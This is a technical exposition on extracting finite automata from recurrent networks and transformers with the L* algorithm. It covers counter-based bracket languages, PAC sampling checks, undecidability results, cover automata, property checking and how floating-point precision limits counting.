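Weiss and colleagues observed this progression in the two bracket networks described earlier, a GRU and an LSTM trained on strings nested up to eleven levels deep. They extracted a DFA from each network twice, with 400 seconds per run. One run used their own equivalence check, which divides the hidden-state space into regions. The other searched for counterexamples among random strings, trying up to 1,000 of each length, shortest first. The last column shows how often the final DFA agreed with the network on the network's training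 strings.

| Network | Equivalence check | Greatest depth reached | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | regions | 8 | 99.98 |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12 |
| LSTM | regions | 8 | 99.98 |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19 |

With the region-based check, the GRU's first four counterexamples were `))`, `(())`, `((()))` and `(((())))`, as in the trace above. None of the counterexamples contained any of the 26 letters that were allowed between the brackets. The search for `))` took 1.1 seconds, and the search for the string of depth eight took 9.2 seconds. Agreement of 99.98% means the final DFA and the network disagreed on about nine of some 44,700 strings.

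Random strings rarely contain nested brackets. With 28 possible symbols, only about 1 in 4,600 random ten-symbol strings is balanced with a depth of two or more, and about 1 in 3 million with a depth of three or more. The random search took 32.6 seconds to find the GRU's second counterexample, `(()i)ma`, and 231.5 seconds to find a 24-symbol string of depth three for the LSTM. Weiss and colleagues also tried grouping the hidden states into up to 100 clusters in advance. The resulting DFAs roughly recognized brackets up to depth three but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

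After depth eight, the next counterexample in the GRU's run was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. It had the letter v among its brackets, and its nesting was no deeper than that of the training strings. The next DFA still resembled a bracket counter, but it no longer matched balanced brackets up to any depth.

The LSTM's run reached the 400-second limit while L* was still processing a counterexample of depth nine. Finding all nine counterexamples had taken only about 47 seconds. If the LSTM had counted one level further, the last step should have been quick. A table with one upper prefix per state has 2,529 cells at depth eight and 3,090 at depth nine, so L* would have had to run the network on at most 561 more strings. The time-out suggests that the LSTM, too, had begun to deviate from the language of balanced brackets, and Weiss and colleagues mention this run alongside runs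 of networks that had generalized badly.

### How many states any DFA needs

A faster learner would get further in 400 seconds, but it would also have to keep adding states. For a language L, let A(n) be the number of states in the smallest DFA that agrees with L on all strings of up to n symbols. Shallit and Breitbart studied this function, called automaticity, in their 1994 paper of the same name. Glaister and Shallit, in *Automaticity III*, note that A(n) is bounded exactly when L is regular.

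For non-regular languages, Richard Karp proved a lower bound in 1967. In the form given by Pomerance, Robson and Shallit (1995), in *Automaticity II*, the theorem states that if L is not regular, then

A(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n.

Karp's bound follows from the classical fact that two DFAs with p and q states that accept different languages differ on some string of at most p + q − 2 symbols. Take a smallest DFA that is correct up to length n and a smallest one that is correct up to length n + 1. They agree on all strings of up to n symbols, so if A(n) + A(n + 1) is at most n + 2, they accept the same language. If this held for every n from some point on, all the later DFAs would accept the same language, which would be L, and L would be regular. So for a non-regular L, A(n) + A(n + 1) is at least n + 3 for infinitely many n. For each such n, either A(n) is at least (n + 3)/2, which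 is the bound for n, or A(n) is at most (n + 2)/2 and A(n + 1) is at least (n + 4)/2, which is the bound for n + 1.

The theorem is stated for infinitely many n, not all n, because the number of states can grow in jumps. Suppose a language over the single letter a contains only a string of 10 a's, one of 10,000 a's, and longer ones at ever larger intervals. A DFA with 12 states is correct on all strings of up to 9,999 symbols. For strings of up to 10,000 symbols, the smallest correct DFA has 9,990 states.

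For balanced brackets (Dyck-1), A(n) grows steadily. Glaister and Shallit cite a lemma by Kaneps and Freivalds that A(n) is the size of the largest set of prefixes in which every two have a continuation that separates them and keeps both strings within n symbols. For even n, such a set consists of the prefixes with 0, 1, 2, … up to n/2 opening brackets, together with the dead prefix `)`, so A(n) is n/2 + 2. For odd n, A(n) is (n + 3)/2, which equals Karp's bound. The hypothesis of depth m in the trace has m + 2 states and is correct on all strings of up to 2m + 1 symbols, so L* uses no more states than necessary.

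The same lemma gives the size of the smallest DFA for other languages:

| Language | Correct up to 10 symbols | Up to 20 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dyck-1 | 7 | 12 | 52 |
| Two Dyck-1 languages mixed | 22 | 67 | 1,327 |
| Dyck-2 | 64 | 2,048 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

If a network keeps one counter, a DFA that matches it on every string of up to n symbols grows in proportion to n. With two counters the DFA grows in proportion to n², and with k counters at most in proportion to nᵏ, because it needs no more than one state for each configuration of the counter machine. If the network keeps a stack, the DFA grows exponentially. For strings of up to 100 symbols, the DFA for a network that tracks one kind of bracket is small enough to print, but the DFA for one that tracks two kinds is too large to store.

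### Growth without counting

L* can also keep adding states when the network's language is regular but needs many states, so a growing hypothesis doesn't prove that the network counts. Dyck-1 cut off at depth 1,000 has a DFA with 1,002 states, and until L* reaches that DFA, its run is the same as on unlimited brackets. Even simple rules can need large DFAs. To accept the binary strings whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1, a DFA has to remember the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

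L* also keeps adding states when a network has generalized badly. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, a regular language that a DFA with about a dozen states can recognize. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but extraction soon showed that it also accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The teacher found another counterexample within five seconds, and L* was still processing it when the 400-second limit ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can represent what this network does. Random sampling found none of these errors in the same time limit.

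Two other networks trained on regular languages behaved differently:

- An LSTM learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct DFA, which needs seven states, after 9.5 seconds. The teacher kept searching for another 85 seconds and then found that the network accepts `aca11`. After 400 seconds the DFA had 118 states.
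- A GRU learned to recognize simple lists in the data format JSON, without nesting. It turned out to accept some lists with no closing bracket, and its DFA reached 441 states.

Unlike the email DFA, both of these agreed with their networks on every training string and on at least 99.9% of random strings. Size alone is therefore a poor sign of how well a hypothesis matches the network. These errors are errors only relative to the language the researchers intended. Extraction aims to recover the network's own language, which includes `25.net`.

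The counterexamples are more informative than the number of states. When a network counts, they all have the same form, and each new hypothesis extends the previous one's chain by another link. Some later methods infer a grammar from this progression. Counterexamples caused by irregular errors have no common form. The GRU's bracket run clearly switches from one pattern to the other.

The fact that L* keeps adding states doesn't distinguish unlimited counting from counting up to a large limit, because both give the same counterexamples until L* reaches the limit. The direct test described earlier, with n opening brackets and then n or n + 1 closing ones, is quicker. A network that passes it at n = 1,000 can't have a depth limit of 8 or 500, and L* would need about a thousand rounds to reach that depth. But a network with a limit of 2,000 would also pass.

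### When L* stops too early

If the equivalence check is weak, L* can also stop on a network that counts. Zuurmond extracted DFAs from LSTMs without looking at their hidden states. Each equivalence query was a test on random strings, and L* stopped as soon as a hypothesis passed. The test gives a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"): with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the approved DFA disagrees with the network on less than a share ε of the strings, under the distribution they were drawn from. For the i-th hypothesis, it needs

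(i · ln 2 − ln γ) / ε

strings, rounded up. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, this is 369 strings for the first hypothesis and 2,449 for the thirty-first.

With these settings, L* stopped on the network trained on aⁿbⁿ after 31 equivalence queries, and on one trained on palindromes after 96. Zuurmond then reduced ε to 0.0001 and γ to 0.01, and neither run finished within the five-minute limit. Whether L* stopped therefore depended on Zuurmond's choice of ε and γ. The DFAs were mostly correct on short strings but rejected most of the longer ones. For palindromes, accuracy began to fall at a length of about 11, and running L* for longer than 50 seconds hardly changed this.

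A DFA can easily pass such a test when the language is sparse. Only one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 over {a, b} belongs to aⁿbⁿ. If the test draws strings uniformly, it will almost never find a counterexample to a DFA that is correct up to n = 9 and rejects everything longer. The guarantee still holds because it limits the error only on strings the test is likely to draw, which don't include the long strings on which counting matters.

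L* can stop too early on regular languages as well. Zuurmond trained a network on a language like the one with the digits 1 to 5. The first extracted DFA returned to its start state after a digit in the wrong place, instead of permanently rejecting the string. Only about 0.3% of the test strings revealed the difference, within the permitted 1%. Of 200 repetitions with the same settings, 119 gave the correct DFA for the language.

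### What a finite run can show

No run of L*, however long and whether or not it stops, can prove whether the network's language is regular. Suppose that L* has run the network on a million strings, each at most 500 symbols long. The strings that the network accepted form a finite set, which is a regular language consistent with every answer. Adding all balanced bracket strings of more than 500 symbols to this set gives a non-regular language that is also consistent with every answer.

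If the network were known to have at most N behavioural states, and the hypothesis has s states, checking all strings of up to s + N − 2 symbols would be enough to tell whether the two agree on every string. But even for s = 10, N = 100 and a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³² such strings.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that even an algorithm that can read a network's weights, and not only its answers, cannot always decide whether the network assigns the same probabilities as a given finite automaton. The result applies to recurrent language models with ReLU units, rational weights and exact arithmetic.

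Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof uses Siegelmann and Sontag's network that simulates a Turing machine. One of its units stays at 0 while the machine runs and becomes 1 if the machine halts. They turn this network into a language model over the single letter a. The score for another a is the value of the halting unit, and the score for the end of the string is always 0. While the machine runs, both scores are 0, so the model gives each option a probability of 1/2, as does a probabilistic automaton with one state. If the machine halts, the score for a rises to 1 and the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The model and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. No algorithm can compute a distance between such models and automata either, because the distance would be 0 exactly when they are equivalent.

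The construction also works for acceptors. With the threshold rule described earlier and t = 0.4, the model accepts every string of a's while the machine runs. When the machine halts, the probability of the end symbol falls to 1/3 and the model rejects. Deciding whether this acceptor agrees with the one-state DFA that accepts everything again requires solving the halting problem, so no program can be a perfect teacher for L* on all networks of this kind.

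Limiting string length makes the question decidable, but it remains hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding whether a model and an automaton agree on all strings of up to m symbols is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. This result assumes m is written in binary, so a short input can specify a very large limit.

For models whose probabilities over all strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability under the model differs from its probability under the automaton by more than c. It goes through all strings until the model and the automaton have each assigned at least 1 − c of their total probability to the strings checked. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c under both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. If the question covers only strings up to a given length, it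 is NP-hard, even for networks with finite precision. This means that no efficient algorithm is known, and most researchers expect that none exists.

The NP-hardness result has little bearing on networks that count. The network in the proof has two hidden units and gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The hardness comes entirely from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula and can follow several paths on the same string. L* produces deterministic automata, which the proof does not cover.

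Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open two questions that are closer to extraction. Both concern the set of strings whose total probability under a model reaches a given cut-off. The first is whether an algorithm can decide if this set equals the language of a given DFA. The second is whether an algorithm can decide if the set is regular when the model is a network trained on a regular language.

Undecidability only prevents the teacher from confirming a correct hypothesis. A teacher that tries all strings in order of length will eventually find a counterexample if the hypothesis is wrong, but will search forever if it is right. With such a teacher, L* reaches the correct DFA for every network whose language is regular, but the teacher never confirms it. An observer can't distinguish this endless search from one that will eventually succeed, such as the 85 seconds that passed before the teacher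 found `aca11`.

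## What a finite automaton approximates when no exact one exists

When a time limit or a weak equivalence check stops L* on a network that counts, the last DFA it proposed differs from the network on infinitely many strings. If they differed on only finitely many, the network's language would be regular, because adding or removing finitely many strings leaves a regular language regular. Whether the DFA is a good approximation depends on which strings matter. One standard requires it to agree with the network on every string up to a chosen length, and another requires it to agree on all but a small share of the strings from a chosen distribution. For any network, some DFA meets each standard.

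### Agreement up to a fixed length

*Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages* (Santean, Campeanu and Yu, 2001) studies cover automata, which are DFAs that accept every string in a finite set. Any other string they accept must be longer than every string in the set. In *Model learning and test generation using cover automata*, Ipate, Stefanescu and Dinca let the user choose the length limit ℓ. Applied to a network, their definition requires the DFA to accept the same strings of up to ℓ symbols as the network, but lets it do anything on longer strings.

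A cover automaton always exists, because only finitely many strings have up to ℓ symbols and every finite set is regular. It can also have far fewer states than an exact DFA, because it may accept or reject any string longer than ℓ. Suppose a network reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those that have at most 50 symbols and no a after a b. An exact DFA has to count the symbols, which takes 101 states. With ℓ = 50, a cover automaton needs only three: one for reading a's, one for reading b's, and one that rejects strings with an a after a b.

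The length limit also changes what counts as a state. Two prefixes are similar if no continuation separates them while keeping both strings within ℓ symbols. Unlike Myhill-Nerode equivalence, similarity is not always transitive. For balanced brackets with ℓ = 4, the prefix `(((` has room for only one more symbol, which can't complete it, so it is similar to both `((` and `)`. But `((` and `)` are not similar, because `))` completes only the first. A smallest cover automaton can treat `(((` like either of them, so there may be more than one smallest automaton.

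Champarnaud, Guingne and Hansel (2005), in *Similarity Relations and Cover Automata*, showed that when one prefix is similar to two others, those two can fail to be similar to each other only if the first is the longest of the three. The number of states in a smallest cover automaton is the automaticity A(ℓ) from the previous section.

Ipate and colleagues use a version of L* that learns a smallest cover automaton. Its table contains 1 for strings in the language, 0 for strings outside it, and −1 for strings longer than ℓ. When the algorithm compares two rows, it ignores suffixes that would make either string too long. For balanced brackets with ℓ = 4, it arrives at these rows:

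| Prefix | No suffix | Suffix `)` | Suffix `))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `(((` | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last two rows agree wherever the comparison applies, so four states are enough. Ordinary L* would receive the counterexample `((()))` and add a fifth state. Here the algorithm ignores that string because it is too long, so it stops.

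In principle, a teacher can now answer equivalence queries by brute force. This means checking 31 bracket strings for ℓ = 4, but more than two trillion for ℓ = 40. Ipate and colleagues, who developed the method for testing software models, combine systematic and random tests to look for counterexamples.

### Agreement under a distribution

The second standard needs a probability distribution D over strings. A DFA's error is the probability that it disagrees with the network on a string drawn from D, and the DFA qualifies if its error is at most ε. (In this section, ε is always the permitted error and never the empty string.)

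One such distribution appears in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022). Before each symbol, the string ends with probability p. Otherwise it continues with a random symbol. The average length is 1/p − 1, which is 19 symbols when p = 0.05.

For every network, every distribution D and every ε above zero, some DFA qualifies. The proof is short:

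1. The probabilities of all string lengths add up to 1. For some n, the strings longer than n therefore have a total probability of at most ε.
2. The network accepts finitely many strings of up to n symbols. These form a regular language, so some DFA accepts exactly these strings.
3. This DFA can disagree with the network only on strings longer than n, so its error is at most ε.

With p = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, n = 89 is long enough. The argument assumes only that the network accepts or rejects each string.

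For any fixed distribution over strings, a qualifying DFA always exists, and the difficulty is finding one small enough to use. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, remarks that a qualifying DFA might not exist because the network's language may not be regular. This is right if one DFA must qualify under every distribution, since a distribution could put all its weight on a single string that the DFA gets wrong.

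The DFA in the proof is little more than a list of strings, and it can be enormous. For a network that tracks two kinds of brackets, any DFA that is correct on all strings of up to 89 symbols has more than 10¹³ states. A much smaller DFA may also qualify, because it is allowed to get some short strings wrong too, but the proof doesn't show how to find one.

L* doesn't search for such a DFA either. It is an exact learning algorithm, so every counterexample makes it separate states, even when the strings that reveal the difference are rare. It has no step that accepts a small error to get a smaller machine. The distribution affects only which counterexamples the teacher finds and when the run stops.

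### The sampling check

To decide whether a hypothesis qualifies, the teacher can use the same PAC check on random strings as Zuurmond. The i-th equivalence query needs

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings, rounded up. Here δ limits the probability that the teacher approves a DFA with an error above ε at any point in the run.

Mayr gives the derivation. If the error is above ε, a random string fails to reveal it with probability below 1 − ε. So r independent strings all fail to reveal it with probability below (1 − ε)ʳ, which is at most e^(−εr). With the sample size above, this is at most δ/2ⁱ. Summing δ/2ⁱ over all queries gives at most δ.

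For ε = δ = 0.01, the sample sizes are:

| Equivalence query | Strings to test |
|---|---|
| 1st | 530 |
| 2nd | 600 |
| 10th | 1,154 |
| 100th | 7,392 |

Each query needs about 69 more strings than the one before, and the first ten together need about 8,400. The formula does not depend on the network's size or inner workings, so the check works on any acceptor, including a transformer.

However, the check also rejects many DFAs that meet the 1% standard. A DFA with an error of 0.9% has less than a 1% chance of passing the first check, because one disagreement among 530 strings is enough to fail. To have an even chance of passing, a DFA would need an error of about 0.13% at the first check and about 0.009% at the hundredth. L* may therefore reject a small DFA that meets the standard and keep adding states.

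Mayr's solution is to stop L* when the hypothesis reaches a maximum number of states or the queries reach a maximum length. A DFA that fails its last check still comes with some information about its error. If it disagrees with the network on k of r strings, Mayr's formula limits the error, with confidence 1 − δ, to

(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. For five disagreements among 530 strings and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5.9%. This is cautious, since the observed rate is 0.9% and an exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 2.5%.

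Mayr tried this on an LSTM that had learned its task badly and disagreed with the intended DFA on 43% of test strings. All 20 extraction runs, with ε = δ = 0.05, hit the limit of ten states. They produced six different DFAs, which had 11 to 13 states because the last step can overshoot the limit. Yet the measured error of these DFAs relative to the network was below 5%, so they were good approximations of what the network had learned.

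### When rejecting everything is accurate enough

A small error can also mean very little. If opening and closing brackets are equally likely, about 0.6% of random 40-bracket strings are balanced. A one-state DFA that rejects every string therefore has an error of about 0.6% relative to a network that recognizes balanced brackets perfectly, which meets the 1% standard.

At this length, the sampling check would probably still turn it down, since 530 random strings contain about three balanced ones on average. The longer the strings, the more easily it passes:

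| String length | Share of balanced strings | Chance of passing the first check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 40 | 0.60% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 44% |
| 200 | 0.056% | 74% |

With two kinds of brackets, only about six in a billion random strings of length 40 are balanced, so a DFA that rejects everything would almost always pass a test on random strings of that length.

Drawing more balanced strings solves this problem but changes the distribution on which error is measured. Suppose half of the test strings are random, as before, and the other half are drawn uniformly from the balanced strings of length 40. A DFA that rejects everything now has an error of about 50%. Among the depth-limited DFAs that L* proposes for brackets, the smallest with an error of at most 1% tracks depths up to 11 and has 13 states. It is wrong only on balanced strings with deeper nesting, about 0.7% of the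 balanced strings of this length. A DFA that is correct on every string of up to 40 symbols needs 22 states.

The same network and the same ε can lead to a DFA with one state or with 13, depending on the distribution from which strings are drawn. A reported error means little unless the report also names that distribution. Zuurmond gives another example, in which strings whose length leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 20 have a special property. If the teacher rarely draws such strings, L* will not learn the property.

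### Does the automaton reflect the network or the observer?

An older objection is that the extracted machine depends on how the researcher chooses to observe the network. Kolen raised it in *Fool's Gold* against methods that divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and treat each region as a state.

Kolen's example is a network with three tanh units that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from a thousand vectors in a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some gave A and others gave B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole space the network moves through. Dividing that space into smaller regions to extract a machine only delays this. Vectors that start in the same region eventually behave differently, so the extracted machine's next state appears random, although the network is deterministic.

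Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, took the argument further with the example of a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer records at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right (r) or the left (l). For each rotation, the record contains a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. The records from wheels of all speeds form a context-free language that is not regular. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each rotation of the same wheels gives three runs of nearly equal length, and the language is no longer context-free. Kolen concludes that it is the researcher's bias that makes a system equivalent to a finite automaton.

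The objection has much less force against L*. Kolen defines two states as the same if they give the same outputs for all future inputs, which is the Myhill-Nerode criterion. L* separates two prefixes only when the network's outputs show that they differ by this criterion. Weiss and colleagues also divide the hidden space, but only to search for counterexamples, so a badly chosen region cannot add a state to the DFA. An acceptor also leaves fewer choices to the observer than a wheel does, since its input symbols and accept-or-reject rule are fixed before extraction starts.

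The objection still applies to states that L* has not separated. If a hypothesis has ten states, the answers in the table prove that the network has at least ten behavioural states, but not that it has only ten. L* returns a DFA whatever network it is applied to, so the finite number of states comes from the researcher's choice of learning algorithm. The researcher also chooses when to stop, which distribution to test on and, for language models, the probability threshold that turns the model into an acceptor.

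Kolen accepts one use of extraction without reservation. When an engineer trains a network only as a way to design a finite-state machine, the network's dynamics may not matter, because the engineer discards the network afterwards. Someone who wants to verify the network itself can't ignore its dynamics.

### From a proof about the automaton to the network

Suppose a user proves that the DFA accepts only permitted strings. If the DFA accepts every string that the network accepts, then the network also accepts only permitted strings. Without a proof of this inclusion, the user's result covers only the strings on which the DFA and the network agree.

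Suppose the ten-state DFA, which tracks depths up to eight, approximates a network that recognizes balanced brackets of any depth. The network filters input for a program that crashes if more than eight brackets are open at once. It is easy to prove that the DFA never accepts a string that exceeds this limit, but the network accepts nine opening brackets followed by nine closing ones, which crashes the program.

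In this example, the network accepts every string that the DFA accepts, so if the DFA accepted a forbidden string, the network would too. But the network may also accept strings that the DFA rejects, so a safety proof can't rely on showing that the DFA accepts no forbidden strings.

Each of the two standards of approximation gives a weaker result. The ten-state DFA is correct on all strings of up to 17 symbols, so the network is safe on those, and adding a filter that rejects longer strings would make the whole system safe. For approximation under a distribution, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) proved the corresponding result in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*. If a DFA passes the PAC check and accepts no forbidden string, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of drawing a forbidden string that the network accepts is at most ε.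 This bound is useful if future inputs come from the same distribution, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can deliberately choose the string with nine brackets.

If the DFA does accept a forbidden string, the network may still reject it, so the user has to run the network to find out. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do this during learning, checking every hypothesis against the property before looking for other counterexamples. If a hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, they run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, that proves a real violation; otherwise, L* can use the string as a counterexample. If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden strings, they use random strings to test whether it accepts everything that the network accepts.

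This last test checks the inclusion that a safety proof needs, but only statistically. It uses ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) strings, where 1 − γ is the confidence. For ε = γ = 0.01, that is about 26,500, compared with 530 for the first PAC check. If the test finds no exception, the conclusion is again that violations are rare under the chosen distribution.

The property can be regular even if the network's language is not. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network that should recognize valid XML documents, whose tags can be nested without limit. A DFA can't check the nesting, but it can check that every opening tag has a closing tag with the same name somewhere after it.

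An automaton can also look perfect because the learner never asked about the strings on which the network fails. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, studied a method that learns grammars for nested strings and assumes that the network rejects every string whose brackets don't match. From a transformer trained on Dyck-1, the method extracted exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, using 136 membership queries. The grammar generates only balanced strings, but the transformer also accepts many unbalanced ones. When da Silva and Yovine changed the method so that it ran the transformer on unbalanced strings as well, the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of 12,001 such queries. (Some of these queries may have repeated the same string, because the method represents strings as trees and several trees can stand for one string.)

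### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of strings that the network accepts and the property forbids, rather than the network's whole language. A membership query runs the network on the string and then checks the property. If the network accepts no forbidden strings, this set is empty, and a one-state DFA describes it exactly, however complicated the network's own language is.

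The set of violations can also be regular when it isn't empty. Suppose a network accepts all balanced strings and, by mistake, every string made up only of closing brackets. Its language isn't regular, so L* would keep adding states. If the property is that accepted strings must be balanced, the violations are `)`, `))`, `)))` and so on, and a DFA with three states accepts exactly these, which gives a readable description of the error. The property doesn't have to be regular either, because the method needs only a program that decides whether a given string has it.

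If the learned DFA accepts at least one string, the network certainly violates the property. Each accepting state comes from a prefix in the table for which the answer was "yes", so that prefix is itself a violation, though other strings that the DFA accepts may not be. If the DFA accepts nothing and has passed the PAC check, violations have a probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Learning the whole language first gives the same guarantee, but L* then also adds states for strings unrelated to the property.

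Mayr, Visca and Yovine first proposed this method in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, to check that a network accepts only permitted strings. The later paper extends it to any question about whether some set of strings is empty. For example, one can compare two networks by learning the set of strings on which they disagree.

If a network counts, its violations can still form a non-regular set. In the example with the crashing program, the violations are the balanced strings with more than eight brackets open at once, and no DFA accepts exactly that set. L* would keep adding states here too, although the first violation it found would be enough to answer the user's question.

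The sampling check may not find that violation. The first hypothesis accepts nothing, because none of the strings in the first table is a violation. If the teacher draws 530 random strings of 40 brackets, each has about a 0.08% chance of being balanced and nested too deeply. There is about a 65% chance that the teacher finds no such string and approves the empty DFA. The user then learns, correctly, that fewer than 1% of strings like those sampled are violations, but the network accepts infinitely many strings that crash the program.

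## Whether bounded precision makes every network finite-state

Nobody would need an approximation if every network that runs on a real computer were a finite-state machine after all. A short argument suggests that it is:

1. The computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits.
2. Between one symbol and the next, the network stores a fixed number of numbers.
3. So the network has only finitely many configurations, meaning combinations of stored values.
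4. So it has finitely many behavioural states, its language is regular, and L* stops if its teacher is correct.

The argument works for recurrent networks, but the resulting DFA can be far too large to use. For transformers, the second premise is false.

### Recurrent networks

An LSTM with ten cells carries ten cell values and ten outputs from one symbol to the next. At 32 bits each, these 20 numbers allow 2⁶⁴⁰ configurations, or about 5 × 10¹⁹². L* with a correct teacher therefore stops after at most that many hypotheses, but this limit is too large to be useful in practice. Even at 4 bits per number, it is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. The actual number of behavioural states can also be far below the limit, and is two if the LSTM has learned parity.

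The argument rests on the unstated premise that the next configuration depends only on the current one and the next symbol. Computer arithmetic can violate this premise, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* gives an example in 32-bit floating-point numbers: (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, but 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) therefore specifies left-to-right addition in its definition of a network. Hardware and compilers may reorder additions for speed, and the order may differ between runs. A network could then accept a string in one run and reject it in another, so there would be no single language to extract.

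Hardware can combine several updates to a linear recurrent layer before applying them, which can change the result even when the order of the updates never varies. For example, a 32-bit floating-point counter at 2²⁴ stays there if two 1s are added one after the other, but moves to 2²⁴ + 2 if the hardware first combines them into a single update.

### Where a counter stops

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds its significant digits. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) lists the sizes of the common formats. A format with p mantissa bits can represent every whole number up to 2ᵖ⁺¹ exactly, but not 2ᵖ⁺¹ + 1, which lies halfway between two representable numbers. The standard rule rounds it down to 2ᵖ⁺¹, so a counter that goes up in steps of 1 stops there, usually far below the largest number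 in the format.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Counter stops at | DFA states for a bracket counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 3 | 16 | 18 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 | 258 |
| 16-bit | 10 | 2,048 | 2,050 |
| 32-bit | 23 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 |

The last column gives the exact extraction target for an LSTM that counts one kind of bracket with perfectly saturated gates. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the counter rises to 256, stays there through any further opening brackets, and then counts down correctly. The LSTM correctly classifies every string of depth 256 or less. But it accepts 257 opening brackets followed by 256 closing ones, and it rejects the balanced string of 257 opening brackets followed by 257 closing ones. The smallest DFA equivalent to the LSTM has one state for each count from 0 to 256 and one dead state. The DFA for Dyck-(1,256) has the same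 number of states but accepts a different language, because it rejects every string that goes deeper than 256.

L* could find this DFA. With one upper prefix per state, the final table has about 133,000 cells, so the network has to classify at most that many strings. For the 32-bit counter, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁴ cells, and many of the strings would be millions of symbols long. L* is guaranteed to stop for this counter too, but it would take too long to be practical.

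(It is a coincidence that the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues also failed above n = 256, since drift caused that failure.)

The number format changes the language a network accepts as well as the limit. With an 8-bit counter that wraps around, the network accepts a string of 256 opening brackets with no closing brackets. Converting a trained network from 32 bits to bfloat16 can therefore change the exact extraction target. For this reason, *An Algebraic View* treats the arithmetic as part of the network under analysis. It also argues that finite arithmetic is not simply weaker than exact arithmetic. Wrap-around integers make modular counting easy, but exact arithmetic does not. Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation of a Turing machine, run in floating point, can recognize only some of the regular languages.

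### What "finite precision" means in different papers

Weiss and colleagues describe their LSTMs as having finite precision and prove that these LSTMs can count without limit. By the argument above, this is impossible if "finite precision" means a fixed number of bits. *An Algebraic View* lists their paper among several that do not specify the details of the arithmetic.

Weiss and colleagues in effect limit only the bits after the binary point, which gives a counter a smallest step but no largest value. A 32-bit format also has a largest value, so it makes LSTMs as well as GRUs finite-state.

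| Work | Its term | What it assumes | Can a counter go on forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | finite precision | in effect, a smallest step but no largest value | yes |
| Sarrof and colleagues | finite precision | a fixed number of bits after the point, any number before it | yes |
| Merrill | bounded precision | bits in proportion to log n for strings of length n | yes |
| *An Algebraic View* | finite precision | a finite set of values and a fixed rounding rule | no, it stops or wraps around |

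So the results do not contradict each other. On real hardware, the difference between LSTMs and GRUs is how high they can count. An ideal 32-bit LSTM can count to 16,777,216, while the GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained made its first errors on aⁿbⁿ at n = 39.

### Why the argument fails for transformers

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier symbols, so its number of configurations has no limit that holds for all strings. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that a string's length is not a parameter of the transformer, so a fixed transformer can in principle read strings of any length, as a DFA can.

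Although this argument fails, fixed-precision transformers may still recognize only regular languages. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, used a different argument to prove this for transformers without positional encodings.

The proof relies on attention weights being rounded. The weights at each position add up to 1, and every number format has a smallest positive number. If that number is 1/N, at most N positions can have a weight above zero. N is about 17 million in the 16-bit format and about 7 × 10⁴⁴ in the 32-bit format. When more than N positions have equal scores, all their weights round to zero and attention returns nothing.

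Each attention output is therefore a sum of at most N terms, each from a finite set of values. A DFA can compute this sum by counting how many earlier positions hold each possible value, up to a fixed limit. The feed-forward network maps finitely many inputs to finitely many outputs, so it amounts to a lookup table. Since the number of layers is fixed, a single DFA can simulate all of them.

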